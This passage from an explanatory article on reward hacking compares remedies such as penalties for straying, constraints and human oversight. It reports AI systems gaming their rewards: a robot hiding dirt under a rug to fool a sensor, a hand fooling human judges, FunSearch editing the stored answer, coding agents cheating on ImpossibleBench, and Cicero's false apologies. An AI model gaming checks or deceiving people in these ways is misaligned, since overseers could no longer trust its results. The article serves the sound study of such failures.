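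| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy only | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits prevented hacking in all four environments. It came close to training on the true reward in two of them and did even better in the tomato game, but in the pandemic simulation it recovered only about a ninth of the possible improvement.

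These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) also found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that agents trained this way still sometimes did things the reference policy never did. The method uses a neural network to estimate how unusual the agent's behaviour is, and that network had received too little training.

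Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy and train the agent to do well on whichever is worst for it. In practice this also produces a penalty for straying, with a strength of √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy reward. That is 0.48 at r = 0.9 and 3.2 at r = 0.3, so a designer who trusts the proxy less gets a much more cautious agent. The resulting agents did better on the worst case and about as well on the true reward, but the designer has to choose r without knowing the true correlation.

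Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that an agent can do worse than the reference policy without causing harm, since the reference policy may be very good. A single reference point also gives no sense of scale. They propose using two reference points, which are how things would go if nobody deployed the agent and how they would go if the state of the world had nothing to do with what people want. In Minecraft, these might be a city that players keep improving and a random jumble of blocks. An agent's failure is catastrophic to the extent that it turns the first into the second. By this standard, the circling boat did almost no harm, because the race would have gone unfinished without it too.

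Skalse's and Laidlaw's definitions also assume that somebody can specify the true reward. In the glucose simulation, Pan's team chose the cost of treatment as the true reward, while Laidlaw's team chose the patient's health. Spending more on insulin to keep a patient healthy could therefore count as reward hacking in Pan's paper and as success in Laidlaw's.

### Four kinds of remedy

Designers can patch a known fault, limit what the agent may do, keep it close to known behaviour, or have people judge its current behaviour. The ratings below are rough because researchers have tried only some of these combinations.

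| Case | Patching a known fault | Constraints | Staying near known behaviour | Fresh oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Boat race | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Hide-and-seek | One exploit at a time | Partly | Yes, but at the cost of new strategies | Yes |
| NetHack | Yes | Unlikely | Probably | Yes, if people watch whole games |
| Atari with human judges | Difficult | Unlikely | Probably | Yes |
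| CoinRun | Yes | No | No | No |
| KataGo | Only for known attacks | No | No | Unlikely |
| Cicero | Untested | Partly | No | Partly |
| Chess-playing language models | One exploit at a time | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Patching is precise and takes little work, but somebody must notice the fault first. It also doesn't stop the agent from searching for another. When researchers stopped StarCraft agents from farming shields, the agents ran off the battlefield instead. Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining a model after each discovery can't reliably prevent it from exploiting unforeseen weaknesses.

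A constraint can come with a guarantee if it covers every exploit. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a game in which a robot should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin but earns reward whenever a sensor stops detecting dirt. It can satisfy the sensor by covering the dirt with a rug, or by picking up a piece and never delivering it. Every piece that disappears from the sensor has therefore either reached the bin or been hidden in one of these ways:

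sensor's count = pieces delivered + pieces hidden

If the software stops the robot from hiding more than K pieces, the number delivered is at least the sensor's count minus K. Osei tested a softer version, which subtracted 2 points for each hidden piece. An agent trained without the penalty delivered nothing, while one trained with it delivered two pieces and stopped using the rug. Both got the same final sensor reading. The second agent also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference. The guaranteed minimum holds only because Osei knew every way to fool the sensor. A designer who had known about the lagoon could have written a similar rule for the boat.

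Keeping an agent close to known behaviour can prevent exploits that nobody foresaw, because human players almost never circle a lagoon or wait on the first level of NetHack for a mold to eat. But it wouldn't have helped in CoinRun, where a coin-seeking expert also runs right in the training levels. KataGo's mistakes came in positions that ordinary games almost never produce, so records of ordinary play give little guidance about them. Staying close to human play can also preserve people's bad behaviour. Cicero's designers did this, and its false apologies probably came from the human play it was kept close to.

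Fresh oversight covers the most cases, but only if the failure is visible during training and people recognise it. For example, judges who saw the simulated robot hand from one angle kept approving its empty grasp. Human feedback can also be used to repair the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell proves that a reward repaired in the way described earlier is no longer hackable in Laidlaw's sense, which means that the policy that maximises it does at least as well as the reference policy.

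None of these remedies would have revealed the problem in CoinRun or KataGo in advance. Researchers found those failures by creating situations that training had left out.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

Software has always had bugs, and programmers fix them. Whidden fixed one by changing a single number, and the StarCraft team fixed another by changing a boundary. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

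These failures differ from ordinary software bugs in two ways. An agent can play millions of games and find a bug that increases its reward, so a fault that a person would meet once a year can become its entire strategy. The fault may also lie in an assumption nobody wrote down, in which case there is no faulty line of code to find. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic management system that might discover a security hole in the road network's software, which its designers had assumed was secure.

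*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, goes too far in calling reward hacking the inevitable consequence of training on a compressed version of what people want. Under Skalse's theorem, a reversal is nearly unavoidable, but whether training reaches it depends on the agent, the environment and when training stops. The objection is largely right about the flowers and the StarCraft boundary, but much weaker for KataGo, whose developers knew exactly what the bug looked like and still couldn't remove it.

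### How common are these failures?

Collections of striking cases can't show how common these failures are. Krakovna's list had about 60 examples in 2020. That would be 10% of 600 projects or 0.1% of 60,000, and nobody knows how many projects there were. The lists leave out agents that worked as intended. They also leave out exploits that researchers fixed without reporting and those that nobody noticed, so hidden failures are probably underrepresented compared with funny ones.

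Experiments do give failure rates, but mostly for conditions that researchers chose because they expected trouble. Pan's team built its proxies to be flawed, and Laidlaw's team tested settings already known for hacking. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which uses ideas from criminology to study when language models cheat, describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that gives programming agents tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule, so nobody has to judge whether a pass involved cheating. But the resulting rate applies only to impossible tasks, which make up an unknown share of real work.

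The nine cases are therefore good evidence of how such failures happen, but researchers can't reliably use them to estimate how often. For that, they would have to record every agent they train, including those that do nothing unusual, and check each for exploits in the same way.

### Would stopping exploits also stop brilliant play?

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play this type of move on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the project, recalled that some people thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and professionals now study it. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the robot arm that flipped a Lego block, and acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

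A penalty for unusual behaviour doesn't separate exploits from original moves either. Suppose people would choose a certain move once in 10,000 similar positions, and an agent always chooses it. In those positions, the usual penalty on actions is about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, while a χ² penalty is about 10,000. The χ² penalty is better at stopping exploits because it is more severe, but this also means it discourages original moves more.

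The conflict is less severe when the reward is trustworthy. In Laidlaw's formula, the penalty shrinks to zero as r approaches 1. AlphaGo's reward was winning, which is what its designers wanted, so they had little reason to keep it close to human play. An agent that stays near human behaviour can also be original. Diplodocus learned with a penalty for straying from human play in Diplomacy, yet as Germany it built an early navy and left its border with France weakly defended. Experts considered this far too risky, but it worked very well.

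A reliable check on the result can separate a real discovery from an exploit. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes programs and other software scores them. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to a known bound in the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics. One of its developers, Alex Novikov, told Dharna and colleagues that it also found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed that answer to make the task easier. The same search produced both, but mathematicians could check the cap set without relying on the scoring software.

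Sometimes the check requires an expert. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to hold plasma steady in an experimental fusion reactor with magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because it put so much mechanical strain on the machine. The team retrained the agent without those coils, and it still controlled the plasma.
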